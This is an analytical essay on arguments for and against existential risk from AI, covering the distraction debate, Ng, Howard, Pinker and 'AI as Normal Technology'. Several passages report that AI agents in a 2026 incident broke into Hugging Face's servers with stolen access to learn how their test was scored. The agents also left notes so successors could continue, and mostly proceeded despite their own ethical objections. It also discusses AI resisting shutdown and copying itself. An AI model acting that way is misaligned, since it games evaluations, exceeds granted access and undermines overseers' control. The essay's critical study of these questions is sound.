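Fiction is a poorer explanation for the break-in at Hugging Face. Films about AI tend to show machines fighting to stay alive, and few if any show machines breaking into a company to learn how their test will be scored. Some of the agents' vocabulary does sound borrowed. They called themselves "the collective", and one asked another whether it would accept "permadeath", a term from video games. But the borrowed words don't show where the plan came from, and the plan makes sense given what the agents believed about the scorer.

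### From misbehaviour to catastrophe

Thorstad doesn't expect sceptics to deny that some leading systems resist shutdown, or that some future ones will unless developers do something about it. He objects to concluding from this that they would resist *while causing an existential catastrophe*. A model that ignores a shutdown notice while working on a maths problem might still stop if carrying on would kill people. Thorstad points out that an AI system can have several goals at once, including respect for what people want, and that the end of humanity would frustrate a great many of them, such as pleasing customers.

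In these incidents, agents at OpenAI wrote down ethical objections and mostly went ahead anyway, which suggests that an agent can have some respect for limits and still put the task first. But one agent that kept using stolen access decided against rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's machines, because it saw huge ethical risks in doing so. METR didn't investigate whether the agents would have done something much more harmful in other circumstances, and a willingness to break into a company's servers is poor evidence of a willingness to kill.

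None of this demonstrates a lasting drive for power either. The agents did seek passwords and control over other people's computers, which is a kind of power, but they did so for a test score. There is no evidence that they would have kept seeking it after the test. The project did outlast individual agents, because those running out of time left notes for successors, who continued the work. A group of machines could therefore pursue a goal for much longer than any one member could, even if no member had a goal beyond its own task. People who look for danger only in the character of a single machine could miss this.

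The agents were also a long way from superintelligence. They spent days trying to defeat a check that didn't exist, they set off their own alarms by accident, and in Britain the most determined of them failed to get past one careful reviewer. Neither their failures nor their successes show whether people could stop a system that made far fewer mistakes. Judging that still requires argument and forecasts of strong AI, which the forecaster's bias can distort as much as before.

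Sceptics who expected machines to stay within their instructions because nobody had given them an instinct to survive or dominate therefore have good reason to reconsider after the events of July 2026. Those who doubted that any machine could defeat a world full of people trying to stop it have much less reason to do so.

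## Does concern about strong AI crowd out present harms?

The break-in at Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon's resignation brought rogue AI to the attention of Congress and the newspapers, and some critics think that attention is misplaced. In their view, a bias toward strong AI makes people watch for a future machine that disobeys, when AI already does harm by following its users' instructions. The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here*, written after Coxon resigned, gives the example of Lavender, an AI tool that, according to the journalist Yuval Abraham, the Israeli army used to draw up lists of people to kill in Gaza. Nobody lost control of Lavender, so research on making AI obey its users would not have helped the people on its lists.

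### The critics' case

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Three days later Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her research on racial bias in AI, replied with three colleagues in a statement for DAIR (2023), the research institute she founded. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media. But they complained that the letter focused on imagined "powerful digital minds" and addressed none of the harms that AI companies were already causing, including exploited workers, stolen data and the concentration of power.

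Part of Gebru's complaint is that people who talk about AI as an agent with its own plans may stop asking who built it and why. She told Pringle (2023) that this way of talking lets a builder say, "It's not me that's the problem. It's the tool." One of her co-authors, Emily Bender, wrote a Scientific American article with Alex Hanna that lists harms they think people overlook, such as wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, and discrimination in housing and health care.

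Undark's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half* quotes Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, who suggested that a superintelligent predator may be the biggest risk for the affluent white men who dominate the discussion, but that "for those who already face marginalization or bias, the threats are here". For instance, courts had used software to predict reoffending, and it was twice as likely to wrongly flag black people.

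A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which the AI Now Institute reproduces in part, also argued that talk of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to compete for it, which brings technology firms investment and weakens the case for regulating them. The editorial added that such talk lets executives and technologists dominate the conversation. Amba Kak, the institute's director, told *Nature* that letters from industry leaders were "essentially drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert".

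Some critics also call the concern science fiction. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, urged people to recognize when "sci-fi is dressed up as science" and to concentrate on today's problems. These two recommendations need different evidence, because a reader could think the science is sound and still want to spend the money on something else.

### The Distraction Argument

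Swoboda and colleagues set out this line of thought, the Distraction Argument, in explicit steps. Slightly shortened, it runs:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - It increases hype and investment.
   - Technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while arguing for self-regulation.
   - AI companies frame public discussion around future risks.
   - Political leaders concentrate on laws about possible future AI.
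2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.
3. Therefore, it distracts from those harms.

They conclude that the claims behind the argument are "largely unsupported". One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, whose letter Gebru attacked, but readers can check their reasons themselves.

For each effect, they ask whether it occurs, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would take attention away from present harms. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they find no evidence that fear of extinction attracted the money. They suggest that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the fear. This is the more natural explanation, since investors had just seen a product that millions of people wanted to use.

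Swoboda and colleagues reply to the point about executives by noting that academics, politicians and civil society figures also signed the best-known public warning about extinction. They add that tobacco and energy executives dominated policy debates by playing dangers down, so industry hardly needs to warn of doom to be heard. The second point is good, but the first doesn't really answer Kak or Crawford, because a list of signatories can include many professors and still leave out the people Gebru wanted to hear from, such as gig workers, migrants at automated borders, and workers traumatized by filtering the output of AI systems.

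Swoboda and colleagues also saw little sign in 2025 that companies steer discussion towards the future, but by September 2026 company leaders were plainly shaping the conversation. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay that month calling for slower development, and that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with him. But calling for slower development does not fit well with trying to escape regulation, and Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* points out that such warnings could lead to pauses in building data centres just when the companies need to grow.

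Critics of the warnings also disagree about what the companies gain. *Nature* feared that talk of doom would weaken the case for regulation, whereas David Sacks, in a post quoted by The Nation, accuses Anthropic of spreading fear to get regulation that suits it. Both could be right if the companies want licences for the largest models but no rules against discrimination. A critic would then have to show which rules the talk of extinction had helped or hindered.

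The second premise treats attention as fixed, so any attention one danger gains must come from another. Swoboda and colleagues doubt this, because someone who becomes interested in AI through one danger may go on to learn about others. They concede that some trade-offs are real. A developer worried about present harms might prioritize removing bias and abuse from training data, which someone worried about extinction might consider useless. Time spent on that work is then unavailable for reducing the risk of extinction.

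### Testing the effect on readers

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) test whether the warnings distract the public, using three online survey experiments from 2024 with 10,800 participants in all. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

They divided the participants into four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Another read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ between groups. Participants then rated catastrophic risks, immediate risks and benefits. The February survey asked what AI was capable of causing. The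 May survey asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter, and the June survey asked all three questions.

The catastrophic headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. They also raised ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms by 0.18 points in February, while any rise in June was too small to distinguish from chance. These ratings should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms. Participants in the June survey also thought immediate harms were more likely than catastrophic ones, whichever headlines they had read.

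One result supported the critics. In May, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they had run, the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the larger June survey didn't reproduce it. Their title slightly overstates their findings, because they found no consistent sign of distraction but didn't show that there is none. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes is more careful and says that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

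Five headlines are also very little exposure compared with years of news coverage. Participants could rate both dangers as equally serious, but a legislator with time for only one hearing has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, likewise accepts that the experiments count against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' time. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

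Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for advocacy groups and think tanks, report that messages about extinction haven't produced sustained public mobilization, and that concern about AI rises when messages deal with jobs, relationships or mental health. Yet The Nation cites a finding by the data scientist David Shor that 64 percent of American voters think it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. People can believe this and still worry mainly about their jobs.

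### Money and laws

Critics who say that talk of extinction draws money away from present harms have seldom produced figures. In the Undark article, Robert Hart called the concern legitimate but found that its supporters relied on intuition. His own example suggests the opposite, since the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge opened with $13 million that a sister centre, known for its work on existential risk, had done most to secure.

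Grants from 2023, when warnings of extinction first became front-page news, provide partial evidence about whether those warnings drew money away from work on present harms. In August of that year, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. It also gave Gebru's institute $1.1 million over two years, compared with $1 million over three years in 2021. Both new grants were larger per year. But foundations plan their grants months ahead, and the two organizations might have received still more if nobody had been talking about extinction. These grants also can't show what funders did after the alarms of 2026.

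Legislation offers more recent evidence. Swoboda and colleagues mention that California Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes in 2024 but vetoed one on catastrophic risk, partly because it didn't address the dangers of smaller, specialized models. In 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act, on intimate images shared without consent, including AI fakes. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026) judged in April that the AI bill most likely to become law was the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors. Its sponsor, Senator Josh Hawley, had also introduced a bill on the use of copyrighted work in training and another that would make developers submit their most advanced models to the government for risk assessment. Senator Richard Blumenthal co-sponsored all three. At least these two senators have stayed interested in ordinary risks while working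 on the gravest ones.

Rules against discrimination have done worse. *America's AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis* (MacCleery, 2026) gives the example of Colorado's AI Act, the first comprehensive state AI law, which lost its ban on algorithmic discrimination and its required impact assessments. MacCleery blames industry, which apparently had more than 150 lobbyists working to weaken the law. She also criticizes the national framework that the White House released in March 2026, which would override state AI laws and has no privacy standard. Fear of extinction is a poor explanation for that framework, since President Trump, whose administration wrote it, dismissed the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world as a "hoax" in September. Present harms can go unregulated because powerful people don't want any regulation.

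The best evidence for crowding out comes from that same month. WLRN described four bills that were before Congress or on their way there. Between them, they would audit developers of advanced AI, require them to keep a way of shutting their systems down, ban superintelligence, and set guidelines for controlling AI agents. None is mainly about discrimination or surveillance. The House had little time, with one week left before a break that would last until after the midterm elections. But the article was about responses to doomsday scenarios, so it would naturally leave out bills on other subjects. To show crowding out, a critic would have to find a bill on present harms that lost its place to one of these.

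Some measures would address both strong AI and present harms. Guidelines that let people trace an AI agent to its builder would help after an ordinary fraud as well as a rogue attack, and Gebru and her colleagues want builders to answer for what their systems do. *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public* (Schonander and MacCarthy, 2026) proposes two complementary laws, one on catastrophic risk and the other on harm to consumers. To attract support from both parties, however, it would postpone action on energy use and jobs, so a programme that covers both catastrophic risk and present harms can still leave out other concerns.

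Geopolitical rivalry, like extinction, competes with present harms for attention. Fakti's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue* reports a CNN interview in which Gebru complained that talk of both geopolitical rivalry and autonomous machines pushes discrimination and corporate power into the background. Competition with China is at least as likely as fear of a Terminator-style AI to have drawn attention away from present harms.

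### Too much attention to a real danger

Even if the critics are right that AI safety gets too much money, that wouldn't show that a rogue superintelligence is improbable. A hospital that spent its whole safety budget on earthquake protection while patients died of infections would be making a terrible decision, but the decision wouldn't be evidence of how often earthquakes happen.

The earlier example of a research programme against extinction shows why the two questions come apart. Suppose that the programme already has its funding, and that a second one would mostly repeat its work and remove only a further ten-millionth of the risk. If the probability of extinction is still 5 percent, the second programme would save 40 of the people now alive, on average. If the same money would save 1,000 lives by correcting faulty hospital software, it should go to the hospitals. That would be true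 even if extinction were *certain* without more research, because the second programme would then save only 800. (Counting future generations could reverse the result, which is one reason Gebru and her colleagues object to longtermism, the view that gives those generations great weight.)

Conversely, a danger with a one-in-a-billion probability might take nothing away from other causes, because hardly anyone spends time or money on it.

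Urgency is a separate matter. In 2023, a public statement warned that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) answered that a global priority should be urgent as well as important, and pointed to the pandemic, the war in Ukraine and climate change. It argued that if the signatories thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres. This is a fair challenge to people who keep building what they say they fear. But a danger twenty years away can be urgent if it takes twenty years to prepare for it, and AI researchers now expect strong AI much sooner than they did when the essay appeared.

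People can easily go from saying that fear of extinction distracts from present harms to assuming that the risk of extinction isn't real. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the *Nature* editorial, quotes the editorial's closing appeal for "serious discussion about actual risks". The word "actual" implies that extinction isn't one of them, which is the point in dispute. A House of Lords committee treated these as separate questions. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, it called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from immediate problems, but it also said that catastrophic risks "cannot be ruled out".

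An argument that a danger is unlikely can support a complaint that it gets too much attention, though, because money spent on a negligible danger is nearly always wasted. Melanie Mitchell makes both points in a 2024 interview with *El País*, which Swoboda and colleagues quote. She first calls it "very unlikely and speculative" that AI will escape control and destroy humanity, and says she doesn't believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. She then complains that the subject takes the focus away from more important things. Her complaint is therefore only as strong as her reasons for thinking that a superintelligence would care about human values, and Carlsmith or Russell could answer those reasons.

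## How to tell a dismissal from a reasoned objection

Melanie Mitchell at least gives a reason for thinking that AI won't destroy humanity, while Matthew Green's remark about people who saw *Terminator* too many times gives none. A dismissal rejects a claim without denying any of the premises offered for it. A reasoned objection names a premise, or a step in the reasoning, and gives grounds against it. Someone who says flatly that no machine will ever outwit a person falls in between, because he denies a premise but gives no reason for doing so.

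Five questions help to sort these remarks. They can't settle who is right, because they are about how someone argues, and even a rude joke may have a true conclusion.

### Five questions to ask

One test is whether the speaker can say which premise they deny and on what grounds. If a conclusion follows from its premises, anyone who rejects it must reject at least one of them. Naming that premise also lets others investigate it. For example, Thorstad doubts that self-improving AI would improve explosively, and Grace doubts that customers would pay for relentless maximizers. The test needs some care with an argument like Carlsmith's, where each premise has only a probability. A sceptic who lowers each of his six figures by twenty percentage points gets a probability of about 0.4 percent for the conclusion without denying any premise outright. That is still a reasoned objection if the sceptic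 has grounds for the lower figures.

One test is whether the objection works against the strongest version of the argument, since refuting a weak version doesn't refute the strong one. People disagree about which version is strongest, so it is fairer to ask whether the objection answers a published version that a well-informed defender of the argument would accept as her own. That version must also have been available when the objection was made. Nobody in 2015 could have answered the six premises that Carlsmith published in 2021, but they could have answered the argument from instrumental goals, which Omohundro and Bostrom had already published.

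A reasoned objection would still stand if nobody had ever made the films, because a film is not evidence for or against a danger. To check, a reader can cross out every mention of killer robots and see what argument is left. Sometimes there is none, but sometimes there is a good argument that the jokes had hidden.

One way to tell is to ask whether the speaker would accept the same reasoning against his own view. Someone who ignores warnings because experts have often been wrong should also ignore experts who say that all is well, unless he explains a relevant difference between the two cases.

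Speakers who can say what would change their minds show that their view depends on evidence, and they give both sides something to look for. But that evidence has to be able to arrive in time. A person who will accept that AI could cause human extinction only after it happens has set a test that nobody can use. If the dispute is about whether a concept makes sense, it is reasonable to ask for a better argument instead of a new fact.

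### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before he became chief scientist at Baidu, the Chinese search company. In 2015 he said in Splinter's *The case against killer robots* that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) quotes a shorter version, "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars."

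The short version leaves out his reasons. In the 2015 interview he argued roughly as follows:

1. Human-level AI will need ideas and algorithms that nobody has yet.
2. Any AI that turns evil is therefore a very long way off, perhaps hundreds or thousands of years.
3. Nobody can work productively on a problem that far away.

The computer scientist Michael Littman, whom Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote in their survey of scepticism, compared early safety work to engineering airbags before anyone has thought of cars. This objection doesn't depend on killer robots. It holds that dangerous AI is unlikely to arrive soon and that safety work done this early is unlikely to be useful, a point that people who warn about AI have to answer.

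Ng's argument is less effective against stronger versions of the warning. He spoke of AI turning evil, and he told an audience at the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) that he saw no clear path to sentient AI, but the argument that humans could lose control of AI doesn't depend on it being evil or sentient.

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy also quote a reply to the Mars comparison. Nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, but companies are already spending enormous sums on more capable AI. A better comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people will breathe there. This is a good answer to the joke, but it doesn't show that early safety work would be productive. Yampolskiy points to the many papers he and his colleagues have published, but published papers can be useless. His better argument is that making AI safe may take longer than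 making it powerful. If safety needs a hundred years of work and strong AI is a hundred years away, people should start now.

Ng was also less sure about the date than his joke suggests. When the interviewer asked whether he expected sentient AI in forty years, he talked about translation programs. He did mention hundreds or thousands of years, but added that he didn't know. Someone who doesn't know when sentient AI will arrive can't be confident that it won't arrive within forty years.

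His remarks about translation do suggest what might have changed his mind. Programs had processed far more text than any person could read in a lifetime but still translated far worse than people, so he inferred that people learn very differently. Programs now translate much better but still need far more text than a person does, so he was right about the difference in learning. His accompanying forecast has held up badly. In both of AI Impacts' most recent surveys, the median researcher gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task before 2050.

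The Mars comparison was therefore shorthand for a reasoned objection when Ng first made it. Anyone who repeats it in 2026 without new grounds for thinking that strong AI is centuries away is only being dismissive. Ng himself didn't always give his grounds. In The Ringer's *Talking AI Disruption With the Man Who Built Google's Brain* (2017), he called lost jobs a real problem, unlike "the specter of evil AI killer robots or Terminator or whatever". On its own, that remark is a dismissal, even though Ng had given an argument two years earlier. It is safer to apply the five questions to a particular statement than to the person who made it.

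### Chicken Little

In 2017 Elon Musk told a meeting of American state governors that AI was an existential risk. Don Howard, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame, answered him in *Apocalyptomania*, a blog post. The title diagnoses a mania, and the post ends with Chicken Little, who decides that the sky is falling when an acorn lands on his head. In between, Howard gives four arguments:

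- People are terrible at forecasting technology. A report that President Roosevelt commissioned in 1937 missed nuclear energy, radar, antibiotics, jet aircraft and computers, even though the scientific basis for nearly all of them already existed.
- Companies build AI for particular tasks, such as driving or translation, because that is what the market wants, and this is likely to continue.
- If extinction counts as an infinite loss, the slightest chance of it outweighs every possible benefit. That can't be right, because every innovation carries some tiny risk of catastrophe.
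- Worry about an apocalypse distracts people from autonomous weapons, surveillance and other problems that are closer.

None of this depends on a film, and most of it is specific enough to check. The argument from bad forecasts is the weakest, because it works equally well against Howard. The 1937 report left out technologies that later arrived, so it is a better warning against expecting no surprises from AI than against expecting too many. Howard also criticizes the inventor Ray Kurzweil for extending the trend in computer chips to all of AI, but in the next paragraph he extends the trend towards specialized AI himself.

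The argument about the market contradicts a premise that Carlsmith later stated, that people will have strong incentives to build systems that plan and act in the world. Howard even wrote that nobody was trying to build a universal AI. He credits Microsoft with the program that beat the best Go players, but it came from DeepMind, a Google company that had openly said it wanted to create general intelligence. Since then, companies have found that millions of people will pay for a single chatbot that writes software, drafts letters and discusses their symptoms. Even a specialized AI could be dangerous if it specialized in hacking.

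Howard's argument about infinity is correct. If L is an infinite loss, then p × L is infinite for every probability p above zero, so a 5 percent risk and a one in a trillion risk would justify the same precautions. Some people who warn about AI do reason this way. Yampolskiy, for example, writes that multiplying even the tiniest chance of superintelligence by "the infinite value of the Universe" seems to count against scepticism. Howard's objection defeats that argument, but it doesn't affect someone who puts the risk at 5 percent and counts only the people now alive.

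In the fable, the sky never hurts Chicken Little, but a fox offers him and his friends shelter and then eats them. Frightened people do sometimes trust the wrong protector, and legislators should remember that when an AI company offers to write the rules. But the fable is not evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

### Eagles and jet planes

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, mixes mockery and argument more thoroughly than Howard does. He adapted his Popular Science article *We're told to fear robots* from part of his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018). The article discusses the "Robopocalypse", which people commonly illustrate with stills from the *Terminator* films. Pinker says the idea makes about as much sense as worrying that jet planes, having surpassed eagles at flying, will one day swoop down and seize our cattle. He begins with the psychology of pessimists, who in his view find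 a new catastrophe whenever the old ones fail to arrive. By C. S. Lewis's standard he should have refuted them first, but he does so later in the article.

The joke about eagles contains the objection that a machine could be cleverer than a person without having a person's wish to dominate, just as a plane can fly better than an eagle without having an eagle's appetite. Pinker had already made this point in the title of a 2015 essay, *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, and Zador and LeCun make it in Scientific American. Pinker's *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* adds that tales of AI disaster project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. That may be true of some tales, but it doesn't answer Russell's argument, because his coffee robot has no wish to dominate anybody.

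Pinker also sees intelligence as a set of tools for particular problems, not an elixir that could solve any problem if there were enough of it. Knowledge comes from testing explanations against the world, and a faster computer doesn't make the world respond any faster. He quotes the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who argues that a superintelligent AI that instantly designed a better chip for itself would still have to manufacture it, which takes a great deal of energy, materials from all over the world, and factories with airlocks. This is a strong objection to a sudden takeover, and its strength doesn't depend on whether the fear came from films. It is weaker against a gradual takeover, in which people run the factories and sell the chips to anyone who can pay, including companies that AI systems largely manage.

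He knows that many people who warn about AI have stopped talking about evil robots. Their newer worry, as he describes it, is that an AI will pursue a goal too literally, for example by flooding a town because its task is to maintain the water level behind a dam. He calls such stories self-refuting because they make two assumptions that he finds absurd:

- People are clever enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of everything without testing it.
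- The AI is brilliant enough to rewire human brains but too stupid to understand what people meant.

The point about stupidity is a good reply to anyone who expects a superintelligence to misunderstand its instructions. Carlsmith's worry is that an AI might understand them perfectly and pursue something else. Pinker can't easily rule this out, because he says that being smart is not the same as wanting something. If he is right, a brilliant machine could know what the townspeople want and not care about it. He could answer that engineers will make sure it wants the right things, but the dispute is about whether they can do that reliably.

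The point about testing is stronger, since engineers do test most machines and correct the faults they find. But it depends on the tests themselves being safe and on the machine behaving the same way afterwards. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy suggest that people might be able to test a superintelligence only once.

Some of Pinker's evidence was about the AI of 2018, so readers can check whether it still holds. He described the programs of the time as idiot savants and cited one that captioned a picture of an impending plane crash "An airplane is parked on the tarmac". He also observed that no program had made a move towards taking over the lab. If that was evidence of safety, then the compromise of some of OpenAI's own systems by its agents in 2026 is evidence of danger. It is not very strong evidence, because the agents were apparently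 pursuing a test score rather than control of the lab.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make a much fuller case for doubt in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish advances in AI methods from the products companies build with those methods and from people's use of those products. Each happens at its own pace, so they expect AI to take decades to transform the economy and society. They also expect people and organizations to stay in control in the meantime, with more and more jobs consisting of controlling AI. They consider superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They think the important question is who has the power to change the world, and that technology has so far added to human power.

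Much of their evidence comes from work in which mistakes have serious consequences. They had earlier listed about fifty uses of software to predict what individuals will do or what will happen to them, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most of these programs still used decades-old statistical methods. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis seemed accurate when its makers checked it, but in practice it missed two thirds of the cases. The program AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars have taken more than twenty years to develop, partly because a car can't learn by crashing thousands of times on public roads.

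They answer the fear of misalignment by arguing that nobody would put an untried system in charge of anything important. It would first have to work reliably where less was at stake, and a system that took its instructions too literally would fail there. A reader who commented on this passage using Hypothesis, a web annotation tool, called the point fair but objected that a superintelligence could talk people into trusting it.

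The break-in at Hugging Face suggests another objection. Narayanan and Kapoor describe systems that receive access because people have come to trust them, but the agents in the break-in took access that nobody had given them. Many of these agents also understood that the attack was outside their task, so a test for machines that take instructions too literally would not have caught them.

The forecasters who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely fast progress, replied in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They list six claims that they reject, quote the essay at length and say what they think is wrong with it. Three of their points are especially relevant here:

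- The least cautious users determine how quickly AI spreads. One study found that 76 percent of doctors were using ChatGPT in clinical decisions, and they had mostly not waited for their hospitals to approve it.
- A teenager can learn to drive in a few months. Self-driving cars may have taken decades only because current AI learns inefficiently, and it could become more efficient.
- Intelligence has no single scale, but neither does size. It may be unclear whether a long, thin snake is bigger than a man, but nobody doubts that a jumbo jet is.

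The point about the jumbo jet shows that "superintelligence" can make sense without an exact scale, but it leaves open how much power a superintelligent machine would have, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor think matters. The figure for doctors shows that AI can spread quickly through a cautious profession, but a doctor who asks a chatbot to check her treatment plan still makes the decision herself. The figure is therefore better evidence against the claim that adoption will be slow than against the claim that people will stay in control.

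The two sides also interpret the same numbers differently. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study in which 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but this use took up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours. The AI Futures Project answers that hours are a poor measure, because an official could get a country's tariff rates from a chatbot in a single sitting.

*AI is not normal technology*, a later reply, disputes the inference that AI must resemble earlier technologies if its effects arrive gradually at first. The objection is correct, since an epidemic also begins gradually. But the original essay's case for human control also relies on how people test and supervise dangerous systems, and that part of the case needs a separate answer.

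The dispute has at least produced testable predictions. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) set out the disagreement jointly with three of the people who wrote the AI 2027 scenario. Those three expect progress to accelerate rapidly around the time that AI automates AI research, and think superintelligence is possible within a decade. Kapoor and Narayanan expect the gradual economic growth that has followed other innovations. If AI systems take over most AI research and the economy keeps growing at its usual pace for years afterwards, the three will have been wrong.

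In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor call the social effects of AI three to five years from now "anyone's guess". They note that the popularity of AI companions surprised most observers, while election manipulation, which many people had predicted, hasn't materialized. This uncertainty is a good reason to distrust a detailed story of disaster, but it also means they should be cautious about their own forecast that people will have decades to adapt.

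### Human error and chances to intervene

Many critics make their case in a sentence or two for a newspaper. Swoboda and colleagues have reconstructed three popular arguments of this kind in explicit steps, which makes them much easier to assess. Besides the Distraction Argument, they examine the Argument from Human Frailty and the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. Slightly shortened, the Argument from Human Frailty runs:

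1. AI can pose an existential risk only in combination with human frailty, such as ignorance, carelessness or malice.
2. If so, people can reduce the risk by reducing the frailty.
3. There are good reasons to reduce human frailty anyway.
4. Therefore, there is little need to spend much on scenarios about superintelligence or an AI takeover.

This argument does not depend on films, and it is clear what its defenders deny. They accept that AI might be dangerous but deny that anyone needs to study a takeover to prevent one. Swoboda and colleagues doubt the opening premise, because several groups of researchers might each act sensibly and danger might still arise when somebody combines their results. A defender could call that a failure to coordinate, which is also a human frailty. But if every harm from technology counts as frailty, the premise is trivially true and doesn't help anyone decide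 what to fix.

The conclusion has a more serious problem. Human error played a part in the worst nuclear accidents, but engineers had to study meltdowns to learn which errors cause them. Similarly, a more careful company might have caught the mistake in the test's design that led to the break-in at Hugging Face, but if it had never studied how agents behave, it would have had little reason to expect that an impossible exercise could end in an attack on someone else. The argument still offers useful advice, because ordinary care would prevent many AI accidents, including some serious ones.

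People who make the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument accept, at least for the sake of argument, that a superintelligence could exist and have goals that conflict with ours. They argue that humans could still decide not to build it, keep control of the energy and chips it needs, stop short of automating the whole economy, keep it away from weapons, and finally switch it off. Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer is "Don't build one." In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked whether people wouldn't notice what such a machine was doing and turn it off. By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk, though he was thinking mainly of malicious use.

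Swoboda and colleagues think it would be too late to rely on most of these opportunities once a superintelligence existed. It could hack into the systems it needed, win people over, and store copies of itself in many places. Declining to build it is more promising, but people would have to recognize the danger in advance and agree to stop. New abilities often surprise AI developers, and no leading company joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute requested in 2023.

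Their reply about hacking and copying depends on how they define superintelligence. A machine that greatly surpasses people in virtually every field will presumably also surpass them at avoiding a shutdown. We can infer little from this about AI that is very capable but makes mistakes. People did stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Noticing the problem was not enough, however, since OpenAI had seen trouble days earlier and restarted its tests.

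The argument's conclusion is also weaker than it sounds. Even if people are able to prevent a catastrophe, they may not do it, just as many smokers are able to quit but don't. The risk depends on how likely people are to use their opportunities, and on whether all the opportunities could fail for the same reason. Suppose there are five opportunities, each with a 50 percent chance of failing. If the failures are independent, all five will fail about 3 percent of the time. If a single cause, such as fear of falling behind a competitor, would make people miss all five, the chance of complete failure is 50 percent. People who warn about AI can agree that every opportunity on the list exists, since a request for a pause is an attempt to use the first one.

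### The same questions for people who warn

Warnings can be as unsupported as dismissals. Musk called AI "more dangerous than nukes", but that remark contains no supporting premise either. A speaker who argues only that Skynet would be terrible has given no reason to fear AI apart from the films.

Yampolskiy offers more than that, but he also labels people who disagree with him. He defines "AI risk denial" as "denial, dismissal, or unwarranted doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus on AI risk", wording he takes from disputes about climate change. The comparison is weak. The consensus on climate change rests on measurements that outsiders can check, but the consensus he describes is largely that of the AI safety community, which people who worry about AI are more likely to join.

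He sensibly distinguishes denying that existing AI systems pose any risk, which he calls "pure denialism", from doubts about superintelligence, which he counts as scepticism because the evidence is weaker and nobody can test a system that doesn't exist. But he later writes that a sharp mind would find it difficult to study the best literature and remain unconvinced. This lets him conclude that any unconvinced reader isn't sharp or hasn't read enough, so no reader's objection could ever count against him.

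His list of sceptics has the same fault, since it includes nobody who has read the strong versions of the argument and found a mistake in them. It consists of non-experts, experts in the wrong subject, professional sceptics, people who don't know the literature, people who have answered only weak versions, and people with a conflict of interest.

Yampolskiy's definition of denial depends on a consensus, but he rejects appeals to consensus when sceptics make them. When they say that most AI researchers aren't worried, he replies that scientists don't settle facts by voting, and that two and two would not make five even if every mathematician believed it. He could say that only safety researchers are the relevant experts, but then researchers in any field could certify its importance in the same way.

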